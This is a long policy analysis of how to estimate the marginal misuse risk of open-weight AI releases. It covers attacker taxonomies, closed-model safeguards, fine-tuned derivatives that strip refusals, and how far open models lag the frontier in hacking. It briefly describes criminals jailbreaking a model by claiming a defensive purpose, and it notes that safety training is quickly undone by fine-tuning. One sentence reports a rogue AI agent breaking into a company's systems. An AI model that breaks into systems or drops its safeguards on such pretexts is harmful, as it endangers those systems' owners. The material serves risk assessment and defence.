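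Z.ai restricted access to GLM-5.3 only until it published the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls these limits temporary and contrasts them with the permanent approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable models to exploit security flaws. Z.ai's approach gives defenders a head start, while registration continues to limit who can use the OpenAI and Anthropic models this way.

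A commentary in Lawfare, written before GLM-5.3 came out, called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, mainly by improving cybersecurity. If this forecast is right, a closed model's safeguards delay the spread of the capability but do not prevent it. That weakens the case for restricting open-weight models permanently. It does not justify treating attackers as though they already had the capability, because defenders may need the extra time to fix their systems.

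A better argument for open models is that restrictions on closed models also keep out defenders. A small company or a volunteer who maintains free software may not qualify for a restricted model, and a classifier may block their legitimate work. An assessor who discounts closed models because attackers can't fully use them must also discount them when estimating how much an open release benefits defenders. The release then looks both more dangerous and more useful. Releasing GLM-5.3, for example, could increase both the number of people able to attack a system and the number able to find its flaws first.

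### A rule for discounting closed models

Closed models belong in the baseline, but only to the extent that attackers can use them. An assessor should compare the release with the closed model as served, with its safeguards, and report the comparison with the unguarded model as a lower bound on what the release adds. Reporting the result without any closed model also helps. In the invented example, the estimate would be 3.6 points, with a range from zero to four. The true figure could be above four if attackers gain from combining models.

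By this rule, the finding that Kimi K3 added nothing over US models without safeguards is a lower bound on marginal risk, and so is the result of comparing gpt-oss to o3 without refusals.

The two figures need different evidence. For the unguarded figure, the assessor needs the closed developer's cooperation or published scores, and should say which. For the figure as served, the assessor should report:

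- which version of the model and its safeguards the testers used, and when;
- how skilled the testers were, and how many attempts they made;
- whether they faced the bans, account checks and costs that a real attacker would face;
- whether they measured success on single requests or on whole attacks;
- who ran the tests and what they stood to gain from the result.

Developers have an incentive to bias estimates of how well closed models' safeguards work. Open-weight developers benefit if the safeguards look weak, because their own releases then appear to add less risk, while closed developers benefit if the safeguards look strong. Government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI are better placed to produce the estimates, provided closed developers let them test the safeguards under realistic conditions.

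The date matters because a closed model can change from week to week. Its developer can fix a jailbreak, tighten account checks or withdraw the model, and any of these changes would increase the marginal risk of an earlier open-weight release. Suppose another developer publishes weights because half of all attempts to misuse a closed model succeed. In the example, the release adds two points on that day. If the closed model's developer then blocks every such attempt, the release adds four points, and nobody can recall the published weights.

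## How does the right baseline depend on the attacker?

Marginal risk depends on the attacker, and changing the attacker usually changes the baseline too. A teenager with a laptop, a ransomware gang and an intelligence service start with different tools, so the same release adds a different amount of risk for each. An assessor who reports a single figure has either picked one attacker or averaged over several.

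### Four attackers

| Attacker | Access to closed models | Skill and computing power | Need for secrecy | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice acting alone | Can sign up, but rarely gets past the safeguards | Little of either | Varies | Web search, closed models as served, and open-weight models that are easy to run |
| Criminal group | Stolen, bought or short-lived accounts | Moderate skill, rented servers | Moderate, since a ban is mostly a nuisance | Existing open-weight models, plus closed models for some of the work |
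| Sanctioned organisation, or state without lawful API access | Only through front companies, resellers or false identities | Moderate to expert, with some chips of its own | High, since the provider's records could reach a hostile government | Mainly existing open-weight models |
| State that trains its own models | Has little need of it | Expert, with large data centres | High, but its own models are private | Its own best model, plus everything published |

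An attacker that needs secrecy may avoid a closed model even if it can get access. An intelligence service may have no trouble opening an account with an American AI company, but it would not want that company to hold a record of an operation against an American target. The baseline for that operation therefore excludes the company's closed model, even if the service's staff use it every day for translation.

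In the earlier invented example, attackers succeed in 4% of attempts with web search, 20% with the best existing open-weight model, 24% with the new release and 40% with a closed model without safeguards. Suppose all attackers would get these rates from the same tools and differ only in which tools they can use:

| Attacker | Tools without the release | Success without it | Success with it | Added |
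|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who can't run any open-weight model | Web search | 4% | 4% | 0 points |
| Novice who can run the new model but not the older one | Web search | 4% | 24% | 20 points |
| Criminal group | Full help from the closed model in half of attempts, the older open-weight model in the rest | 30% | 32% | 2 points |
| Sanctioned organisation | The older open-weight model | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
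| State with a model as good as the best closed one | Its own model | 40% | 40% | 0 points |

Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that some open-weight models run on a personal device while others need specialised hardware. The result for a novice therefore depends almost entirely on convenience, and a small model could help many novices but be of no use to a state.

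A novice would probably get less out of the same model than an expert, so 20 points is on the high side. But novices can still gain a lot. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a March 2026 trial in which novices with several leading chatbots were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with only internet search. The trial measured knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

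An open-weight release may make no difference to the state with its own models. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that his main concern was authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones, and that whether those models had open weights was irrelevant. But a state that trains its own models can still be behind. If the state's best model reached only 22% in the example, the release would add two percentage points.

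### A taxonomy of attackers

James Zhang wrote the taxonomy paper as a master's project at Tsinghua University and posted it online in August 2026. The paper replaces labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced" with six attributes, divided into 29 tiers in all.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main basis for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through an existing interface | Achieves what the field thought impossible | A standard vocabulary for sharing intelligence on cyber threats |
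| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Research on how people acquire skills and unwritten know-how |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster doing everything | An institution of 100 or more people | A study of 254 cases from a terrorism database |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | A model for analysing computer intrusions |
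| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | The costs of past attacks |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months | Terrorists' planning times, and how long intruders stay in a network undetected |

Zhang chose the attributes from themes that recur in four earlier works: a RAND report on protecting model weights, another on the biological capabilities of AI agents, an analysis of how to deter weapons of mass destruction, and Lockheed Martin's division of a cyberattack into stages. The tiers come from existing theories or from data. For the financial tiers, for example, nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, the September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the Aum Shinrikyo cult's sarin programme cost about $69 million. Zhang regards the top financial tier as preliminary because so few cases exist.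 The boundaries for time horizon are also rough, because one source measures preparation before a terrorist attack and the other measures time spent inside a network after a break-in.

Zhang collected every description of an attacker in 12 companies' safety policies. One of the most specific came from the start-up Magic, which described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Nvidia and Cohere described no attacker. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly not published such descriptions.

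Zhang proposes that developers fill in a profile of the attacker before testing and use it to design the test. One of the paper's two worked examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone over several months, with a university laboratory and less than $1,000. The other is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million and no more than a week. A safety policy might call both "moderately capable", but Zhang suggests a different test for each. The microbiologist's test would use participants with real expertise to see whether a model helps with planning. The test for the criminal group would run over several sessions to see whether the model fills gaps in their knowledge.

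A profile would also affect details such as how many attempts a model gets. Moonshot allowed three attempts per task when it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit software flaws. That limit suits the group with a week better than an attacker who can keep trying for six months.

Zhang argues that without a shared description of the attacker, each assessor is "measuring a delta against a different zero". The taxonomy only partly fixes this, because it has no attribute for access to closed models or for the need for secrecy. A criminal gang and a sanctioned organisation could match on all six attributes and still have different baselines. An assessor who uses the taxonomy to estimate marginal risk should add the two missing attributes.

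Zhang puts the microbiologist in a technical tier whose members run their own models, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chatbots. The mismatch matters because an open-weight release could directly help someone who runs their own models, but may not help the person Zhang describes until somebody else hosts the model or makes it easier to use.

### Who can get access to closed models?

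Sanctioned organisations officially have no access to the leading American models. Companies in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran cannot use Anthropic's commercial services, and OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, according to the Daily Tribune's *AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese owned entities* (2025). RTÉ reported that in September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies elsewhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic acknowledged that restricted companies had kept using its services, for instance through foreign subsidiaries.

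OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their checks in 2026. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) reports that OpenAI requires organisations using its API to verify themselves with an identity document, and that each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. These rules make it harder to open accounts in bulk and resell them. OpenAI also planned, from November 20, to screen services that resell direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026).

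These checks do shut people out. In October, Черкесова's *Anthropic усилила блокировки Claude* reported that users in Russia and Hong Kong had lost access to Claude even through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Other users told Meduza that Anthropic had blocked them after they verified their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which adds that Anthropic has not confirmed nationality as the reason. Enforcement also looks uneven. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reported that some users lost their accounts after showing a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs.

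Many customers who break Anthropic's rules still get access to its models. According to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, Anthropic disclosed before its stock market listing that 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to have broken its policies or terms. That would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, most of which may have nothing to do with sanctions or attacks, and excludes customers Anthropic never caught. TMTPost also describes a user in mainland China who kept an account for more than a year, until Anthropic closed it because its system mistook the user for a child.

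State-linked attackers have also gained access to closed models. Anthropic attributed the espionage campaign it found on its own service to a Chinese state-sponsored group. An assessor therefore can't assume that *p*, the share of attempts in which attackers get a closed model's full help, is zero for every group that the rules exclude.

Most of the evidence about open-weight models concerns criminals. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2. Some had succeeded just by telling the model they wanted to protect their company. A ransomware analyst added that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots, jailbreak prompts and stolen API keys could now build their own tools from the downloaded model. But the consultant said that much of the AI-written malware found so far was not very good, and that attackers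 were not yet skilled enough to do what they wanted.

There is little comparable public evidence of sanctioned or state-linked groups running open-weight models. We would expect this whether or not they run them, because only closed developers can monitor use and report it. An assessor who estimated *p* by counting published incidents would therefore set it too high, so it is more honest to give a range. In the example, the release adds four points for a sanctioned group if *p* is zero and three if *p* is 25%.

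### What export controls can do once weights are public

Export controls can change an attacker's baseline, but not always in the intended direction. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

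Lawfare reported that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 the day after the order. For those three weeks, attackers who had been using the two Anthropic models had a weaker baseline, so GLM-5.2 added more to what they could do than it otherwise would have. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. Its legal basis is also uncertain because, according to the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when someone abroad sends a prompt to its model and gets a reply.

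Export rules can't retrieve published weights, and the United States has not tried to require a licence to publish them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that a January 2025 rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but did not cover open-weight models. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so its baseline would rise as open-weight models improved. *The Open Weight Paradox* reports that officials thought the benefits of publishing weights without a licence outweighed the risks at the time. The government stopped enforcing the rule before it had much effect and formally removed the controls on weights in November 2026.

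The rule that removed them also tightened controls on computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips going to data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An attacker needs far fewer to run one copy of a downloaded model, so the rule will not stop a small group from using one. But the rule could make it harder for a state to train its own models or run thousands of copies at once. If so, that state would remain more dependent on models that others publish, and each open-weight release would add more to its abilities.

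Governments could instead restrict publication. MacCarthy argues that safety reviewers need the power to keep dangerous open-weight models from the public, and compares the claim that only law-abiding users would obey a ban to a familiar argument against gun control. In the United States, such a ban might conflict with free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech. A US ban also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who publish most of the capable open-weight models. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) writes that China has not yet decided how to balance openness with control.

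### Combining the results

An assessor who has estimated the marginal risk for several attackers still has to help somebody decide whether to publish. Averaging the added success rates is simple but can be badly misleading. Suppose criminal groups make 990 attempts a year and a violent extremist cell makes ten, with these invented figures:

| Attacker | Attempts per year | Added success | Extra successful attacks | Damage per success | Extra damage |
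|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 990 | 2 points | 19.8 | $100,000 | $2 million |
| Extremist cell | 10 | 20 points | 2 | $500 million | $1 billion |

Averaged over all 1,000 attempts, the release adds 2.2 points, barely more than the two points for the criminals alone, even though the cell accounts for almost all of the extra damage. This is because the cell makes only 1% of the attempts, and the average weights all attempts equally, regardless of how much damage they do.

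Weighting each attacker by harm avoids the problem:

> total added harm = the sum, over all attackers, of attempts × added success rate × harm per successful attack

This is the best measure in principle, and a developer could compare the result with the benefits of release. But nobody has reliable figures for rare attackers. If the cell made one attempt every ten years instead of ten a year, the extra damage from its attacks would fall from $1 billion to $10 million a year. That is still five times the criminals' share, but it could lead to a different decision. The formula also assumes that the release doesn't inspire anyone new to try.

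Experts emphasize different aspects of how such groups will use AI. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will use it opportunistically, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* notes that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern. Both could be right, since most extremists might use AI for propaganda while one group uses it for a major attack.

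Another option is to judge the release by how much it helps the attacker who gains most from it. Assessors then don't have to guess how many such attackers exist. But that attacker may be a teenager who defaces websites. Also, if assessors define attackers narrowly enough, they can find someone who gains a lot from almost any release. The rule makes more sense if it covers only attackers who could plausibly cause severe harm.

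Reporting each attacker separately, with the baseline and the assumed value of *p*, preserves the most information and lets readers substitute their own estimates of how common each attacker is. Zhang's paper gives no rule for combining profiles, but its format suits this kind of report. However, a developer can draw attention to whichever result looks most reassuring.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the separate results and treat common crimes differently from catastrophic ones. For fraud and ransomware, police and insurers have enough data to support a rough harm-weighted total. For attackers who might kill thousands of people, the developer should set a limit for each profile before testing, and should not let small effects on other attackers offset a result above it.

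## Do fine-tunes, merges and distilled models count towards a release's risk?

Publishing a model's weights also lets other people turn them into new models, known as derivatives. If attackers use a derivative that nobody could have made without the release, the estimate of the release's marginal risk should include the derivative's effect. It is harder to predict which derivatives people will make, and to decide how long the original developer should be held responsible for them.

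### How people make derivatives

| Derivative | What its maker does | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Trains the model further on new data | Adds skills or removes refusals |
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone | Much the same, at lower cost |
| Quantized copy | Stores the weights less precisely | Needs less memory, but can have weaker safeguards |
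| Merge | Combines the weights of several models without further training | Mixes their skills, but can weaken safeguards |
| Distilled model | Trains one model on another's outputs | Passes on skills, though not necessarily refusals |

Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights, so closed models can be distilled too. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. This rule is practical for cataloguing models, but it excludes distilled models trained from scratch. An estimate of a release's risk should include such a model if its dangerous skills came from that release.

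Derivatives can add risk even when their makers mean well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards through harmless-looking fine-tuning. Standard evaluations often fail to detect the damage.

### How many derivatives appear, and how soon

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, mapped which models on Hugging Face were derived from which others. As of February 3, 2026, they found 270,177 adapters, 243,502 fine-tunes, 124,908 quantized copies and 14,455 merges. Most of these derivatives probably have no bearing on attacks. They relied largely on uploaders' own statements about their models' origins, so they would have missed derivatives whose makers hid the source.

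A few base models account for much of this activity. The largest connected group contained 44% of all the models in the network. Wei and colleagues also examined whether developers build on derivatives or go back to the parent. For each of 29,286 models in the middle of a family tree, they looked at new models from the next 90 days:

> disruption score = (*X* − *Z*) / (*X* + *Y* + *Z*)

*X* is the number of new models built on the derivative but not its parent, *Z* the number built on the parent but not the derivative, and *Y* the number built on both. The average score was −0.53, so developers mostly built on the parent rather than the derivative. The score exaggerates this preference, because a popular parent's other derivatives all count towards *Z*. Still, an assessor who cannot follow hundreds of thousands of models could cover much of the activity by watching a small number of base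 models.

Watching only a model's direct derivatives would not be enough. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1 over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model: 13 quantized copies and five fine-tunes. The other 128 descended from two of those fine-tunes.

Quantized copies can appear within days. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on August 28, 2026, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the German site KIberblick. By September 6 the *GLM-5.3* model card listed 37 quantized copies and three fine-tunes. KIberblick puts the minimum memory for the 753-billion-parameter model at 217 gigabytes. That is about 2.3 bits per parameter, which only a heavily quantized copy could achieve. These early derivatives therefore mattered mainly for letting more people run the model, and less for adding skills.

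Casper and colleagues report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. How soon these versions appear is less well documented, but Özcan and colleagues write that misuse can spread almost immediately after a release. An assessor should therefore assume that a version without refusals will be available from the start.

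### How GLM-5.3 improved on a published model

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026) found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking skills as similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February.

Five weeks later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has the same base model. Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, including the increase to 54.4% on ExploitBench. On ExploitGym with a two-hour limit, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks, up from 29.

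Z.ai mainly wanted a better coding model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company applied GLM-5.2's training recipe to a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces that rewarded the model for completing tasks. AI agents built some of these workspaces because Z.ai's developers could not make enough. Some tasks rewarded the model for finding security flaws, and it got better at this, as Z.ai intended. But its ability to exploit flaws increased more than planned.

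This change was less apparent in broader tests. GLM-5.3 scored 60 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 53 for GLM-5.2. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that GLM-5.3 ranked second on FrontierSWE, an outside test of software engineering, while GLM-5.2 ranked fifth. Someone who used such results to decide which derivatives needed a security test could have underestimated GLM-5.3.

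However, publishing GLM-5.2 did not cause GLM-5.3, because Z.ai already had the weights and could have trained the new model without releasing the old one. The case is better evidence of how much a published model can still improve with more training. It doesn't show that an outsider could have achieved the same gain, since Z.ai had its own training recipe and did not disclose the data specific to GLM-5.3. OpenAI's attempt to improve gpt-oss at hacking, described earlier, achieved almost nothing. Later training can therefore add anything from almost nothing to the tens of percentage points that Z.ai gained on its own model.

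### Improvements after the release test

An assessor who tests a model only on its release date will miss what people later make from it. But comparing the best derivative with the baseline from the release date would overstate the release's effect, because people also improve other models in the meantime.

In the earlier invented example, attackers succeed in 20% of attempts with the best existing open-weight model and 24% with the new release. Suppose that a year later the best derivative of the older model reaches 26%, while the best derivative of the new one reaches 34%:

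| Date | Success without the release | Success with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release day | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| One year later | 26% | 34% | 8 points |

The release-day test measures only half of the later effect, which is eight points. Comparing the new derivative's 34% with the original 20% would overstate that effect as 14 points, because attackers would have gained six of those points without the release.

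The assessor cannot know the second row before release, but they can estimate it by fine-tuning both models with the same effort and adding a margin for methods they haven't thought of. Testing the main derivatives after release would show whether the margin was large enough. It couldn't undo the release, but it would help defenders prepare and would improve the estimate for the developer's next model.

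### Derivatives with several parents

A merge may depend on every model that went into it. In Wei and colleagues' network, for example, Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B descends from models by both Google and Alibaba.

Suppose someone merges the older 20% model with the newer 24% model and the result reaches 30%. For a decision about the newer model, the relevant figure is ten points, because the older model is already public and attackers would fall back to 20% without the newer one. If the older model were the one missing, they would fall back to 24%, a loss of six points. Those six points need both parents, so attributing ten points to the newer model and six to the older one counts them twice. An assessor who wants to attribute risk to both parents can avoid this by dividing the shared gain with a formula.

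Distillation makes a model's parents harder to identify. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from two closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios's request for comment, and the claim is unproven. If it is true, some of GLM-5.2's capability came from models whose developers had not published the weights. Z.ai would still have been the one that made that capability available for download, so including the closed parents in the baseline would not reduce what GLM-5.2's release added.

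### Derivatives in the next baseline

Once a derivative is public, it becomes part of the moving baseline for later releases. Suppose that, a year after the release in the example, another developer wants to publish a model that reaches 33%. The new model adds nine points to the original model's 24% but nothing to the derivative's 34%. The comparison with the derivative is correct for attackers who can find and run it. But the new model looks harmless in that comparison only because the earlier release was more dangerous than its own test showed.

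The same developer could even benefit from its earlier underestimate. If it published the 24% model, it could later release the 33% model and report no marginal risk, and the gain to 34% would appear in neither assessment.

GLM-5.3 has raised the baseline for other companies. A model that scored 50% on ExploitBench would have been nearly 18 points ahead of Kimi K3 just before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but would have added nothing on that test a day later.

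A separate risk record should be kept for each model family. When a developer reports what a new model adds to the current baseline, it should also update the estimates for its own earlier releases, including what their derivatives now make possible. This would at least keep old underestimates visible. It is a better remedy than leaving derivatives out of the baseline, which would count help that attackers already have as risk added by new releases.

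### Resisting and tracing changes

Developers would have less to account for if they could make their models hard to modify in dangerous ways. Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, several of which concern tamper resistance. Fine-tuning can undo most current safeguards within dozens of training steps. Researchers often report that their stronger defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome even a defence that lasted thousands of steps.

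Removing hazardous material from the original training data works better for some subjects than for others. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out whole scientific fields seems to give more durable protection than filtering out toxic language or narrow topics. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, where the dangerous skills overlap with the ones defenders need.

Developers have published little about these methods. Casper and colleagues reviewed the documentation for ten widely downloaded language models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. Only the documentation for gpt-oss included tests of harmful fine-tuning. They found no mention of tamper-resistant training or tools for tracing derivatives, though the developers may have used some without reporting it.

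One way to trace derivatives is to put a watermark, a hidden identifying signal, into the weights or the model's behaviour. But fine-tuning, merging and quantization can make watermarks undetectable. Researchers can also compare two models' weights to infer whether they are related, but mapping all of Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons. Casper and colleagues identify four further gaps:

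- Most methods assume that a model has one parent, so they don't handle merges.
- They rarely work between models with different designs, which is common in distillation.
- They cannot accurately measure how much each parent contributed.
- They may fail when someone deliberately hides a model's origin.

Newer research covers some of this, mostly on small models. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tests a method on descendants, including merges, of models with 1.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses 160 descendants of language models with up to about 8 billion parameters, while GLM-5.3 is more than 90 times larger.

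### Where responsibility might stop

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, anyone who modifies a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of the modified version, with legal duties of their own, if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25 operations.

This rule covers people who substantially retrain a model, but computing power is a poor measure of added risk. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to reach the one-third threshold, and merging involves no further training, so people who make these derivatives usually would not become providers, however dangerous the result. The guidelines also treat later training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the guidelines applied to Z.ai's models,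 GLM-5.3 would probably count as a continuation of GLM-5.2.

Licences aren't a reliable way to decide which derivatives count either. Laufer and colleagues found that derivatives tend to have more permissive licences than their parents, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

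Open-weight developers could argue that only foreseeable derivatives should count. They cannot control what strangers make, and a small contribution to a model built five years later is weak evidence that the original release was careless. Holding them responsible for every derivative would also discourage releases that mostly help legitimate users, because no developer could show that all future derivatives would be safe.

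Critics can reply that the most harmful changes may be the least expected. Even Z.ai did not foresee how much its own training would improve GLM-5.3's ability to exploit flaws. A rule based on what a developer foresaw would also reward developers who avoided looking for risks. A fairer rule would count what a competent tester would have foreseen, including at least the removal of refusals and fine-tuning for known dangerous skills.

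It is reasonable to blame developers only for harms they could have foreseen, but a risk estimate should also account for harms they could not. An assessor can allow for surprises without predicting each one, just as an insurer sets aside money for accidents it cannot predict individually. More harms also become foreseeable as evidence accumulates. After GLM-5.3, the developer of a strong open-weight coding model can no longer treat a large improvement in hacking ability from later training as unforeseeable.

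## How much risk comes from making a capability available sooner?

If one developer doesn't publish a capability, another may do so within months. An open release would then mainly change when attackers get the capability, and its marginal risk would be the extra harm they do before they would have got it anyway. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) applies this argument to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking skills. Lambert thinks that if its weights had leaked then, security incidents would clearly have increased, but the outcome would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". By late August anyone could download GLM-5.3, which Lambert considers to be in the same class.

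### The timing formula

The simplest version of the argument needs only two numbers:

> extra harm = extra incidents per month × months brought forward

Suppose attackers cause four serious incidents a month, and a new open-weight model would raise this to ten. Its developer publishes it five months before anyone else would have published an equally capable one. The release causes six extra incidents a month for five months, or 30 in total. After that, attackers would have had the capability anyway, so the release adds nothing more.

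The formula shows that an estimate of marginal risk must include how long the added risk lasts. In the earlier example with 50 attempts a year, the new release added two successful attacks a year compared with existing open-weight models. If an equally capable open-weight model would have come out six months later, the release adds one successful attack in total.

For a rare catastrophe, an assessor can use probabilities instead of incidents. If a model raises the monthly chance of a mass-casualty attack by 0.1 percentage points, making it available five months early adds about half a percentage point to the overall chance of an attack.

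Releasing a model sooner also brings its benefits sooner. Baptista and Chen report that the AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems. Z.ai had published the model only weeks earlier, so Hugging Face would have needed another tool if the release had been delayed by a few months.

### When the loss outlasts the months

The formula assumes that defenders end up in the same position whichever date the developer chooses. But they could use five quiet months to fix their systems. Suppose this work would lower the later rate from ten incidents a month to seven. The cost of publishing early then depends on how quickly defenders do the same work once attackers already have the model:

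| When the model comes out | Incidents in months 1–5 | Incidents in months 6–10 | Extra incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| After five months, with defenders ready | 20 | 35 | None |
| Now, and defenders still need five months | 50 | 35 | 30 |
| Now, and defenders need ten months because they are busy with attacks | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Now, and the attacks push defenders to finish in three months | 44 | 35 | 24 |

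If defenders never finished the work, the release would cause three extra incidents every month for as long as the systems stayed in use. The scenario in the last row is the most favourable to early release. It is possible, since organisations often put off security work until something goes wrong, but the people who repair software also respond to break-ins. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that incident responders were already strained in October.

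### Measured gaps between open-weight and closed models

Researchers measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones because nobody can observe how many months a release brought a capability forward. That would require knowing when the capability would have become available without the release.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking skills by four to seven months. AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a gap of six to ten months.

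AISI used two kinds of task. The first kind tests single skills, such as exploiting a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that take a specialist with over ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

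The second kind requires a model to carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. On the 32-step company network that testers also used for Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than single-skill tasks. A model may also stall because it can't stick to a long plan, rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

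The open-weight models arrived later but cost less:

| Model | A run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network | Average cost per single-skill task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time (GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro with Opus 4.5). AISI used the developers' advertised prices, and real costs may differ. At those prices, an attacker with $1,000 could pay for 21 network attempts with GLM-5.2 and 11 with either Opus model. An open-weight model released later at half the price could therefore cause more incidents a month than the closed model did, even ignoring the closed model's safeguards.

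AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did little to optimize their performance. It also warned that the result didn't show whether open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Open-weight models soon matched those jumps on at least some tests. In December, after Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three new networks, AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" while the models available for download had become more capable.

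The US government's CAISI, which also matched GLM-5.2's hacking skills to those of Opus 4.6, put the model's overall abilities level with GPT-5.2, from six months earlier. CAISI borrowed its method from school testing. It gives each model *i* a skill level *θ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δ*, and assumes that:

> chance that model *i* solves task *j* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*))

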